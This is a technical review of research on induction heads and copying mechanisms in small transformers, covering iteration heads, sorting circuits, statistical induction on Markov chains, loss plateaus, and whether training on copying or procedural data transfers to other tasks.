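The plateau grows linearly with sequence length in the theory of Wang and colleagues, but quadratically in the theory where both layers learn together. These results are probably compatible, since the extra factor comes from the untrained first layer. This could be tested by giving a model a perfect previous-token head from the start. If the explanation is right, the growth should change from quadratic to linear.

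The size of the starting weights matters in some theories but not in others. When the query and key weights are separate and start small, the plateau should be longer the smaller they start. In the 19-dimensional analysis, a single matrix replaces both, and the model learns even when its weights start at zero. Training both versions at several starting sizes would show how much of the delay comes from inside the attention head.

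Finally, an experimenter could train a model for a very long time on a small, fixed set of sequences. If slow gradients are the only obstacle, the model should eventually learn to copy. Below the threshold of Lavie and colleagues, however, longer training should not help, because copying is not yet the most probable solution.

None of these theories predicts when induction heads will form in a model trained on ordinary text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes both when and why they form as unclear for natural language. It also finds no simple relation between when they form and the final validation loss, so a model that learns to copy earlier does not necessarily end up better at predicting text.

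## Do mechanisms found in copying models appear in other algorithmic tasks?

Models trained on sorting, arithmetic or statistics can resemble copying models in their components, such as previous-token heads, or in how they learn, with a long plateau and then a sudden drop in the loss. But a model can learn abruptly without any of the heads found in copying models, and one that develops an induction circuit might do so smoothly.

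To show that two tasks share a component, a study has to find a head that does the same job in both and check by intervention that the model depends on it. A similar attention pattern isn't enough, as positional copying shows. Similar loss curves are also weak evidence that training proceeds the same way in both tasks, since a plateau can have many causes. Researchers have to measure what changes inside the model during the plateau, then alter it and see whether the plateau changes length.

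### Finding the next input by position

Copying belongs to a larger family of tasks in which a model reads a list and updates a running result after each item. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers on three of them. The models wrote out every intermediate result, which makes this a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning. Each sequence contains a token that names the task, the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_L$, an end-of-input marker, and then the states $s_1, \dots, s_L$, where

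$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

| Task | Next state | Input | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary copy | $x_t$ | `1 0 1 1` | `1 0 1 1` |
| Parity | $s_{t-1} + x_t$, modulo 2 | `1 0 1 1` | `1 1 0 1` |
| Polynomial iteration | $s_{t-1} x_t + 1$, modulo 11 | `3 5 2` | `1 6 2` |

To write state $t$, the model needs the previous state and the input $x_t$. The previous state is the current token, so it is already in the residual stream. Finding $x_t$ is harder because the length of the input varies.

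Cabannes and colleagues worked out how two layers could do it and called the mechanism an iteration head, although it involves both layers. Suppose the model has read `1 0 1 1` and written two states. Leaving out the task token, the inputs are at positions 1 to 4, the marker at 5 and the two states at 6 and 7. The model produces the third state in four steps:

1. The first-layer head at position 7 attends to the marker and copies its position, 5.
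2. The first MLP computes 7 - 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second-layer head attends to position 3 and copies the input there.
4. The second MLP combines that input with the current state and outputs the next one.

They then trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of up to 32 inputs. Models trained only on copying or only on parity developed the predicted attention patterns. For a given input length, these patterns hardly varied with the tokens, unlike those of an induction head, which depend on which tokens match.

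Interventions supported this account. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers forced the attention into the ideal patterns, but fell almost to chance when they removed either the first head's attention to the marker or the second head's attention to the next input.

In another experiment, the researchers separated the lookup from the update by training a model on copying and then retraining only its second MLP on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The attention layers therefore found the right input for both tasks, and only the update had to change. In more general settings, Cabannes and colleagues found that the second head's value and output matrices and the unembedding also took part in the update.

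Matching on token identity could not do this lookup. In the parity example, the current token after two steps is the state `1`. Three of the four inputs are also `1`, and none of them has any special connection to that state. The model has to track its position, which makes the iteration head a form of positional copying. It also has to subtract positions, which the RASP-L language forbids, so the RASP-L conjecture gives no reason to expect success on longer strings. (That conjecture is itself in dispute: Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested it on hundreds of synthetic tasks and did not find support for it.)

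Not every model learned this circuit. When the embeddings were too narrow, the second head could not reliably point to every position, and some models learned a workaround. The first head attended one place back within the input, so each position stored two neighboring inputs and the second head needed to point only to every other position. This first head is a previous-token head, but it halves the number of positions the second head has to distinguish and is not part of an induction circuit. Finding a previous-token head therefore does not show that a model copies by matching.

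Parity can also be computed another way, because it depends only on the number of 1s. A head that attends evenly to all inputs produces the proportion of 1s, and an MLP can combine this with the length to determine whether the number is odd or even. Cabannes and colleagues found that even a one-layer model could learn to write the correct parity states, which it must have done without an iteration head.

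Models can't solve polynomial iteration by counting, because the order of the inputs matters. The input `3 5 2` gives the states `1 6 2`, while `5 3 2` gives `1 4 9`. This restriction may explain why models learned it faster than parity. On strings of up to 16 inputs, models trained on parity alone took about 1,000 epochs to solve it. Models that spent their first 200 epochs on polynomial iteration had already formed the lookup, and solved parity within 300 epochs in total. The researchers suggest that parity is slow to learn because its many solutions pull the weights in different directions.

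### Copying and sorting with random labels

In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) looked for the smallest transformer that could copy, reverse, group or sort a list. Each item had one of five shapes, one of five colors and one of five textures. Grouping put items of the same shape (or color) together and otherwise kept their order. Sorting ordered the items by one feature and used the other two to break ties. The models were trained on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested on lists of 26 to 50.

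Each item had a random number as its label instead of an ordinary position encoding, and the numbers increased along the list. For example, a list of three items might have the labels 3, 8 and 20. The model had to output the labels along with the items. Training used labels up to 50 even on short lists, so longer lists contained no unfamiliar labels. Two-layer sorting models with these labels generalized well to longer lists, though they made more mistakes as length increased. Models with ordinary position encodings did worse, even on lengths they had trained on.

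One layer with one head was enough to copy or to reverse. Li and McClelland do not say what rule the head learned, but the labels allow a simple one. If the model has just written the item with label 8, a copying head can attend to the next higher label and a reversing head to the next lower one. The current token contains the label needed for the lookup, so no earlier head has to supply it. In a block of random letters without labels, a record of each token's predecessor serves a similar purpose, but creating that record takes an extra layer.

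Sorting required two layers with one head each. One-layer models with one or two heads learned which items tend to come first and last but failed in the middle of the list. In the two-layer models, the first head attended to items that had the same shape as the current one and had not yet been output. The second head attended almost entirely to the next item. Attention to the end-of-sequence token also rose toward the end of every shape group, even the early ones. This suggests that the model treated each group as a separate small list.

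The sorting heads divide the work between layers as an induction circuit does, with one head gathering information that another uses to choose a position. But a sorting model has to find the next item in an order, whereas an induction head looks for a token equal to the current one. The evidence for the sorting heads' roles comes mostly from attention patterns, so it is weaker than the evidence from interventions on iteration heads.

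Li and McClelland also trained single models on six tasks at once. A two-layer model with one head per layer could no longer learn all six. Adding heads helped more in the second layer than in the first, and the best model had one head in the first layer and four in the second. Ablating one of its heads usually hurt performance on several tasks, so the heads did not each specialize in a single task.

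The published version of this work, *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2023), adds that the layers prioritize information that guides attention over information that only has to reach the output. The earlier experiments show the same tendency. Models that sorted by features predicted features more accurately than labels, and on long lists the features were harder to predict in copying than in sorting. If language models that copy showed this tendency too, they would represent the token they match on more precisely than the token they copy, whereas one of the hypotheses about narrow induction heads assumes the reverse.

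### Comparing slots instead of tokens

Copying can also be the last step of a task that requires following a rule. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a small encoder-decoder transformer, in which one half of the network reads the whole prompt and the other half writes the answer. Each half had two layers with eight heads per layer. A prompt defines some symbols and functions and then poses a question, as in this example:

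| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Symbols | `A = red`, `B = blue`, `D = pink` |
| Function | `B S D = pink blue pink` |
| Question | `A S B` |
| Correct answer | `blue red blue` |

The function `S` writes its second argument, then its first, then its second again. Every color in the answer appears in the prompt, so the model can copy it, but it has to work out which one to copy. The trained model answered 94% of new questions correctly.

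Tang and colleagues traced the answer back through the heads. In the function's definition, each color on the right picks up the slot of its symbol on the left. `D` is in slot 3 and `B` in slot 1, so `pink blue pink` becomes the slot sequence 3, 1, 3. The `B` in `B = blue` attends to the `B` in the question and picks up its slot there, 3. `blue` then attends to the `B` before it and picks up the same number. The slot sequence starts with 3, so the output head attends to `blue`, which carries that number, and copies it as the first word of the answer.

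This output head works much like an induction head, except that it compares slot numbers instead of token identities, so the same circuit can apply a function to any symbols. The model still matches token identities at an earlier step, where it uses one `B` to locate the other.

To test whether the model relies on the slot numbers, the researchers swapped the two arguments' slot numbers inside the network. The output head then attended to `blue` in a question where it would have attended to `red`. Random swaps had no such systematic effect. Swapping the slot numbers lowered accuracy from 94% to 76%, a smaller drop than a complete swap would cause, which the researchers attribute to other heads that also contribute to the output. This is stronger evidence than an attention pattern because the effect went in the predicted direction.

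The same roles appeared in a second model with more layers, longer functions and an accuracy of 96%. But the mechanism was narrow, and accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the function symbol from the middle (`A S B`) to the front (`S A B`). Training had not required a more general solution because the symbol was always in the middle.

### From one match to an average over matches

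When several earlier positions match, an induction head splits its attention between them. This causes errors in ordinary copying but is correct for estimating probabilities.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. For an unfamiliar chain, the best way to estimate the next state is again to count which states followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

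Suppose the current state is `A`, and earlier occurrences of `A` were followed by `B`, `B`, `C` and `B`. A head that divides its attention equally among those four following states and copies them will predict `B` with 75% probability and `C` with 25%. This is a statistical induction head, and it needs only the induction circuit, with states in place of tokens.

The researchers identified the circuit by replacing the information on one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. The circuit did the matching, but most of the information passed through the first MLP, which an induction circuit doesn't require.

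Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them instead of learning this circuit, and used the context only to identify which chain it came from. The first layer again attended to the previous state, but the second layer averaged over the whole sequence instead of matching anything. The second MLP then used the average to select the memorized probabilities. Gibson and colleagues call this a task recognition head.

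The average must preserve which state followed which. If each position held the sum of its own state and the previous one, the pairs `A B` and `C D` would give the same average as `A D` and `C B`. The first MLP avoids this by turning each pair into a vector that is not just the sum of its parts. To confirm the role of the average, the researchers took it from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into a sequence generated by another. The model's predictions then followed the chain the average came from.

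With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the statistical induction head formed first and memorization later replaced it. The 7,000 figure was extrapolated from how long the replacement took. The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit develops faster. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled this threshold, and giving the second MLP the chain's identity directly raised it tenfold.

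### Inferring a task from examples

Copying also fails when the answer isn't in the context. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) extends Reddy's item-label task to cover this case. Each of several tasks assigns its own labels to the same items, so item `a` might have label 7 in one task and label 2 in another. The model sees four item-label pairs from one task and then a query item that is not among them. It has to infer the task from the pairs and recall the label that task gives the query, which is a small example of meta-learning (learning how to learn a new task).

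With three tasks and one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each one.

| Accuracy | Attention in the first layer | Attention in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | From the query to itself | From the query to itself |
| About 75% | From the query to the labels | From the query to itself |
| 100% | From each label to its item | From the query to the labels |

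A model at the first level ignores the examples and guesses among the query's three possible labels. At the intermediate level it uses the labels but not the items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain why this helps in a simpler version with two tasks, $K$ items and $K$ labels, where no item or label appears twice in a context. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item and cannot be the answer. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the model has to guess, so its accuracy should be

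$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

The formula gives 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the intermediate attention patterns closely matched these predictions. Since the advantage shrinks as the number of items grows, the formula also fits the finding that models with 128 or more items skipped this level.

The final circuit begins as an induction circuit does. Each label attends to the item before it, so the label's position comes to represent the pair. But no pair contains the query, so the second layer doesn't match the query to a pair. The circuit is closer to the task recognition head of Gibson and colleagues. Both pair neighboring tokens and collect the pairs, and an MLP then applies a rule stored in the weights. Minegishi and colleagues take the shared first layer as a sign that copying contributes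 to meta-learning. The evidence is indirect, because similar first-layer attention could arise separately in each task.

With two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy mostly disappeared. One head kept attending to the query while the other developed the final circuit, still passing through the intermediate pattern first. The mechanism can therefore change without a visible step in the accuracy curve.

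### Which components are specific to copying?

These studies make it possible to compare what each model's lookup depends on.

| Task | What the lookup compares | Does a head pair neighboring tokens? | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random block | The current token and earlier predecessors | Yes | The model copies it |
| Binary copy, parity, polynomial iteration | A computed position and the input positions | Only in a workaround | An MLP updates the state |
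| Sorting | Features of the items | No such head reported | The model outputs the next item |
| Functions of symbols | Slot numbers | Yes, a color with its symbol | The model copies it |
| Many Markov chains | The current state and earlier predecessors | Yes | The model averages the matches |
| Few Markov chains | Nothing | Yes | An MLP recognizes the chain |
| Several labelings of the same items | No match for the query exists | Yes, a label with its item | An MLP applies the inferred rule |

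The most general similarity is that a head in one layer writes information that a head in a later layer uses to choose where to attend. Any lookup needs this if the current token and the stored tokens don't already contain what the later head has to compare. An OV circuit that preserves a token's identity is almost as general, since a model that finds an item usually has to pass it on. Neither mechanism is good evidence that a model has learned to copy by matching.

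Previous-token attention seems to depend more on the layout of the data than on copying. It appears when the useful information is in pairs of neighboring tokens, even if the model never matches or copies anything, as with data from a small number of Markov chains. Many copy tasks also have this layout, because the answer comes right after the matching token.

The most specific feature combines a record of each position's previous token with a test of whether that token matches the current one. Outside copying, the only clear case here is estimating probabilities for unfamiliar Markov chains, which amounts to copying from several places at once. A task can also require exact copying without producing any of this, as the iteration heads trained on binary strings show. The components depend much more on how the data identifies the right position than on whether the task is called copying.

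### A plateau with one head and no softmax

Abrupt learning seems to be more widespread than any of these circuits. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head to compute a moving-window sum. The first output repeats the first input, and every later output is the sum of two neighboring inputs, modulo 17:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17.$$

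For the input `3 15 4`, the answer is `3 1 2`. The lists had 16 numbers, and the model used linear attention, which has no softmax. The model has only one ordinary layer, so it cannot form an induction circuit, yet its loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. A plateau therefore requires neither two heads that depend on each other nor the sharp response of a softmax. With softmax attention, the plateau was longer.

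During the plateau, the model learned to copy the first number but got most of the rest wrong. Its outputs also became repetitive, and within about 50 training steps, around 80% of neighboring outputs were equal. The average cosine similarity between the network's internal vectors at different output positions, excluding the first output, rose to about 0.95, where 1 would mean that they all point in the same direction. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. The similarity appeared after the attention layer, not before it.

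Meanwhile, the attention was improving. The researchers measured the share of total attention (in absolute value, since linear attention can be negative) that went to the inputs needed for each output. It rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and had already increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. The researchers then intervened to test whether attention was causing the delay.

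| Intervention | Effect on learning | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long plateau | About 0.95 |
| Multiply attention to the correct inputs by 10 from the start | Faster | About 0.6, and only briefly |
| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Much slower | High for longer |
| Fix the embeddings, queries and keys at their trained values | No clear plateau | About 0.45 |
| Also fix the values and the attention output | Slightly faster still | About 0.15 |
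| Fix the MLP, or the embeddings and output layer | Plateau remains | Still high |

The last row controls for the possibility that any trained part would help equally because it leaves the model less to learn. A trained MLP made little difference, while trained attention removed the plateau, so learning where to attend was the main bottleneck. This resembles the result of the clamping experiments on induction heads, where the sudden drop also depended on which parts still had to learn.

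### Why some lookups have no plateau

A task can depend on attention and still have no plateau in the loss. Gopalani and Hu trained the model to repeat the first input at every output position, so that `3 15 4` gives `3 3 3`. The loss fell without a noticeable plateau, although accuracy stayed low for a short time. Every output in this task uses the same input position, and the model tends to repeat tokens early in training anyway. Copying or reversing the whole list produced only a very brief plateau.

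That brief plateau is weak evidence about induction circuits, because the copied lists always had 16 numbers, so the model could copy from a fixed distance.

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn in some tasks. One possible reason is the number of inputs that attention must find at the same time. In the moving-window sum, the inputs run from 1 to 16. A head that finds only one of the two inputs can rule out just one value of the sum, which lowers the loss only from 2.83 to 2.77 nats. Finding both lowers it to 0. In positional copying, one input determines the answer, so even slightly more attention to it helps.

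Their other tasks fit this explanation. Running totals need the previous total and the next input, and addition needs two digits and a carry. In another task, the model receives a list and a permutation, and must find an entry of the permutation before it can find the right item. All of these tasks had a clear plateau. Copying by matching also fits, since the record of the previous token and the match are of little use separately. If the explanation is right, the plateau is a sign that a task needs several parts at once, and copying is just one such task.

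Partial solutions are also widespread, but their form depends on the task. In the permutation task, the model first output the right items in the wrong order. This resembles the early stage of copying, when a model guesses among the tokens in the context. This kind of partial solution can occur only in tasks where the answers come from the input. In the addition task, the model first learned the final carry, which has no counterpart in copying.

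The length of the plateau can vary with the data even when the circuit is the same. For the statistical induction head, Gibson and colleagues derived a waiting time proportional to $N / \log N$ when the model predicts only the last state of a sequence of length $N$. Lengthening the sequence from 256 to 1,024 states would make the wait about 3.2 times as long. In the earlier theory for lists of item-label pairs, the wait grows with $N^2$.

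The difference probably comes from weak correlations in the Markov chains. Averaged over many chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps before, which slightly strengthens previous-token attention from the start. When the researchers removed this correlation by replacing the second-to-last state with a random one, previous-token attention grew in proportion to the square of training time rather than to time itself, so it started much more slowly. Experiments with simplified transformers agreed with the theory, but the theory does not cover more sophisticated training methods and position encodings.

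## Does training on copying help a model learn other tasks?

Training on copying can help a small transformer learn another task, but the clearest gains are on tasks that also require copying. To measure this transfer, researchers train a model on a source task and a target task, either one after the other or mixed in a single run. They compare how well it learns the target task with a baseline trained on that task alone. They need several runs of each model because the random initial weights can change the result a lot.

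Beating the baseline doesn't show that the model reuses a mechanism. Each of the simpler explanations needs its own control.

| Other explanation for the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The source exposed the model to longer inputs | An unrelated source task with equally long inputs |
| The model trained for longer | The same total computation spent on the target alone |
| Training left the weights at a better size | Shuffled source weights, or a baseline with better-chosen initial weights |
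| Any data made of the same tokens would help | Source sequences with their tokens in random order |

Shuffling moves the trained numbers around at random within each layer. The numbers keep their sizes, but any circuit they formed is gone. The share of the gain that survives is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with shuffled weights} - \text{baseline accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with trained weights} - \text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

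If the baseline scores 60%, the shuffled weights 80% and the trained weights 90%, two thirds of the gain from the trained weights doesn't depend on a learned mechanism.

### Handling longer inputs with help from a related task

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that sees only short examples of one task can solve longer ones if it also trains on long examples of a related task. They trained transformers with six layers, six heads per layer and RoPE, picking a task at random at each training step. For each combination of tasks, they trained five models that differed only in their initial weights, and counted only exact matches as correct.

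| Main task | Longest in training | Auxiliary task | Longest in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | Sums without carries, and positions of carries | 32 digits |
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | Subtraction, digits reversed | 32 digits |
| Addition, digits reversed | 8 digits | Multiplication with written steps | 16 digits |
| String copying | 16 characters | Looking up what follows a substring | 32 characters |
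| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 characters | Each of the two operations alone | 32 characters |
| Depth-first search of a maze | 32 nodes | Shortest path through a maze | 64 nodes |

Models trained only on the main task failed on inputs longer than those in training. When models also trained on the auxiliary task, the best runs handled main-task inputs up to roughly the length of the auxiliary task's inputs. The maze result also held when the main and auxiliary tasks were swapped.

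Addition shows why a related task can help. With reversed digits, 54 + 37 becomes `45+73` and the answer is `19`. One auxiliary task is to compute the digit sums without carries, `18`, and the other is to compute the carries, `01`. Adding these position by position gives `19`, so a model that can do both tasks on long numbers only has to combine their results. Training with just one of the two tasks worked less well than training with both, and the sums helped more than the carries.

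In this study, training on an auxiliary task improves string copying, the main task. The auxiliary task gives the model a string such as `fVOBA1fR` and then part of it, such as `fVO`, and the model has to supply the next character, `B`. This is also copying by matching. A model that copies a whole string can do the same lookup at every step, and the auxiliary task gives it practice at longer distances. The result is good evidence of transfer between two copy tasks, but it doesn't show that copying helps with other kinds of tasks.

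Cai and colleagues paired addition with a task in the same format where the model only had to copy the first number. This copying task did not help the model add longer numbers, so training on longer inputs alone can't explain the cases where transfer succeeded. Pairing string copying with string reversal also failed, even though every character of a reversed string comes from the input. Copying forward requires finding the character after a match, while copying backward requires finding the one before it, which may be why practice in one direction didn't extend to the other.

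The transfer was unstable. Some runs failed, and accuracy on 17- to 32-digit additions kept rising and falling during training while accuracy on shorter ones stayed high. The best of five runs therefore overstates what a researcher should expect from a single run.

Cai and colleagues also varied the main and auxiliary training lengths for addition between 4 and 256 digits. They measured transfer by the generalization gap, the average difference in accuracy between the main and auxiliary tasks across test lengths. The gap was smallest when the auxiliary length was between half and twice the main length. However, the gap is also 0 when both tasks fail at the same lengths, so a small gap does not by itself show transfer.

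Models without position encodings showed weaker transfer in most task groups. This is surprising because such models often handle longer inputs better than models with RoPE, as Jelassi and colleagues found for copying. The difference may be because RoPE represents distances between tokens explicitly, so the auxiliary task could train the model on long distances that the main task never reaches. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

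### Do the two tasks share attention heads?

Cai and colleagues compared the attention behind each pair of tasks in two ways. First, they added up the differences between the two tasks' attention weights in every head. Second, they ablated each of the 36 heads in turn and recorded how much accuracy fell, to map which heads mattered for each task, then took the average difference between the two maps.

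For related arithmetic tasks, the differences on both measures tended to shrink at the same points in training as the generalization gap. For string tasks, only the differences in ablation maps followed the gap, possibly because a head can do the same job in two tasks while attending to different positions. In the failed pairing of addition with copying the first number, neither measure followed the gap.

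Similar ablation maps suggest that the two tasks share a circuit, but they don't prove it. An ablation map shows how much a head matters, not what it does. If removing a head lowers the scores on both tasks by 60 points, the maps agree perfectly at that head, even if it finds the next character in one task and the end of the input in the other. This is a realistic concern because Kissane and colleagues found that many heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated functions.

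Accuracy alone can also create a correlation. A task that the model always gets wrong has no accuracy to lose, so its map is blank. If the maps include lengths where the model initially fails the main task, they will become more alike as accuracy on that task improves, whichever heads the model uses for it. Even if the tasks do share heads, the sharing might be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause.

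A researcher could test whether the transfer requires shared heads by letting each task use only its own half of the heads throughout training. If addition still extended to longer numbers, shared heads would not be necessary. Another option is to train on the auxiliary task first, freeze the heads it needs, and then train on short examples of the main task.

### Starting from weights that learned to copy

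In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained each model on one source task, then for 10,000 steps on one target task, usually in ten runs with different random seeds. Procedural data means sequences that a simple program generates. Most of the models were tiny, with two layers, four heads per layer and a 16-dimensional residual stream.

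| Source task | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IDENTITY | `1 2 3 > 1 2 3` | Copy the input |
| SET | `1 2 2 > 1 2` | Copy it without the duplicates |
| STACK | `1 2 3 P > 2 1` | List what remains, newest first, where `P` removes the newest item |
| Nested brackets | `( [ { } ] )` | Predict the next bracket |
| Shuffled brackets | `( [ { ] } )` | The same, without correct nesting |
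| Cellular automaton | Rows of 0s and 1s | Compute each row from the one before |

IDENTITY is plain copying, and SET is copying with a filter. The output of STACK also contains only tokens from the input, but the model first has to work out which ones are left on the stack.

The target tasks included retrieval, addition of five-digit numbers, addition of ten-digit numbers with the digits reversed, and sorting ten numbers. In the retrieval task, the model reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and has to give that marker's value. Shinnick and colleagues transferred the whole model, only its attention layers, or only its MLPs, and started the remaining parts from random values. They then trained all parts. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

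| Starting weights | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11 | 59 | 76 | 83 |
| IDENTITY, whole model | 19 | 55 | 43 | 20 |
| IDENTITY, attention only | 99 | 70 | 45 | 91 |
| IDENTITY, MLPs only | 7 | 58 | 72 | 75 |
| SET, whole model | 19 | 53 | 45 | 94 |
| SET, attention only | 89 | 81 | 54 | 98 |
| SET, MLPs only | 8 | 60 | 71 | 74 |

Training on copying helped most with retrieval, but only when just the attention layers were transferred. Retrieval is itself a copy task, since the answer is the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The gain from 11% to 99% is therefore another case of transfer between copy tasks.

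Results on the other targets were mixed. The attention layers from SET clearly improved addition and sorting. Those from IDENTITY raised sorting accuracy from 83% to 91%, but with ten runs each, the difference is less than two standard errors and could be chance. Both sources made reversed addition worse, and transferring the whole IDENTITY model reduced sorting accuracy to 20%.

The best source also differed by target. Shinnick and colleagues treated STACK as the best source for retrieval, where transferring its attention layers gave 98.9%, although IDENTITY did just as well at 99.0%. Nested brackets did best on addition (88%, with 16 types of bracket) and sorting (99%, with 8 types). The cellular automaton reached 91% on reversed addition. No source was good for every target, which is evidence against the idea that any prior training helps in general.

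Shinnick and colleagues attribute the failures of whole-model transfer to MLPs that had become too specialized for the source task. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the MLPs from that of the embeddings, because transferring only the attention layers changes both. In whole-model transfer, when the vocabularies did not correspond, every token of the new task started with the same vector, the average of the old ones, while in attention-only transfer the tokens started with different random vectors. Identical vectors did not always prevent learning, since whole models trained on four types of nested brackets reached 98% on retrieval.

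An induction circuit could explain why attention layers still help when the embeddings are new. In Song and colleagues' model, the later head's QK circuit roughly reversed what the earlier head's OV circuit had done to a token's vector. This would let the circuit match tokens using almost any set of vectors, including random ones. The attention weights alone could therefore contain most of the circuit. Cabannes and colleagues similarly found that the lookup from a copying model could be reused for parity. But Shinnick and colleagues did not look for induction heads in their models, so this explanation is a guess.

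### Simpler explanations for the gain

Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights of the best model for each target before the second stage of training.

| Target | Source | Random weights | Trained weights | Shuffled weights | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | STACK, attention only | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 | 7% |
| Addition | 16 types of nested bracket | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 | 7% |
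| Reversed addition | 8 types of shuffled bracket | 76.4 | 90.1 | 82.9 | 47% |
| Sorting | 8 types of nested bracket | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 72% |
| Predicting a word in simple stories | 4 types of nested bracket | 40.2 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 64% |

Nearly all the gain on retrieval and addition depends on how the weights are arranged, while most of the gain on sorting may come from their size. The figure for reversed addition is unreliable because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 23 points for both random and shuffled weights. Adding random noise to the weights gave similar results. At a noise level of 0.05, retrieval fell to 51%, while reversed addition stayed at 91%. None of these tests used IDENTITY or SET, so the evidence that copying leaves a reusable arrangement of weights is indirect.

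The extra training is harder to rule out as an explanation. The source stage could last up to a million steps, compared with 10,000 for the target, and the baseline got no additional steps to compensate. A model learning retrieval can also spend a long time on a loss plateau, so accuracy after a fixed number of steps doesn't show whether the baseline would have caught up with more training.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick et al., 2026) added more source tasks and controls. Attention layers trained on reversing a list gave 98.6% accuracy on retrieval, and layers trained on copying a list with one token deleted gave 91.8%. Layers trained on merging two lists without duplicates (UNION) gave only 11.7%, about the same as random weights. Every token in UNION's output comes from its input, so a source task can require copying and still not help with retrieval. Shuffling the tokens in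 the best source task's sequences lowered retrieval accuracy to 10.3%, again close to the baseline.

They also tested whether the source task only teaches heads to concentrate their attention. They measured concentration by the entropy of a head's attention weights, which is low when most of the attention goes to a few tokens. After training on STACK and then retrieval, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to attending evenly to about two tokens. The other three had about 3.0, equivalent to 20 tokens. Transferring only the three most concentrated heads preserved the benefit. But when they pushed three heads of an untrained model toward the same entropy, the model did much worse, so the heads must also attend to the right tokens.

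### Language and code

Jiang and colleagues then trained models of 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters on procedural data before ordinary pretraining. For the larger datasets, they chose UNION, SET and sorting, which had done best on small collections of text and code. They had also considered plain copying but did not choose it.

The smallest models reached the baseline's loss with 55% as much web text, 67% as much code and 86% as much school-style mathematics. The web text and code results took only 2.1 million procedural tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, training first on UNION lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. Smaller models gained less than one percentage point on two commonsense reasoning tests, from 37.3% to 38.2% on one and from 27.6% to 28.3% on the other.

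Most of the benefit came from the attention layers for pure code, but from the MLPs for natural language. Since the induction circuit is in the attention layers, this is evidence against the idea that the language models improved because they started with an induction circuit.

Newer work casts doubt on how much such a first stage helps. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier result in which training on cellular automata improved perplexity by 5.4%. When they reduced the size of the initial token embeddings, the baseline improved by 9.0% and the advantage from training on cellular automata disappeared. This fits the shuffling result for simple stories, where most of a small gain remained after shuffling removed the learned arrangement of the weights.

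When Stern and colleagues held total computation constant, the synthetic data they tested never beat natural text on validation loss, even when the natural text was the same 100 million tokens repeated. Adding a synthetic stage to the normal training helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not with a billion. The models also lost their skill at the synthetic task once ordinary training began. The synthetic data included a retrieval task, where the model looks up the value of a name defined earlier, but not SET, sorting or UNION, so the results don't refute those of Jiang and colleagues. They do show that a baseline with a single initialization is not enough. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) extends the tests to five synthetic tasks and up to 100 billion tokens of natural text. Its title is more favorable to the method, though not to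 its use for teaching grammar.

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) is the most direct test of training on copying. They mixed short copy sequences into ordinary text, each made of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The chance of inserting a sequence before a text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end. The number and size of training steps matched those for models trained on text alone.

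| Parameters | Perplexity, text only | Perplexity, with copying | Loss of accuracy without top induction heads, text only | Same, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 19.5% | 14.5% |

Training on copy sequences made models of every size worse at predicting text. It made little difference on standard benchmarks, where the models saw a few worked examples before each question. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best when trained without copy sequences.

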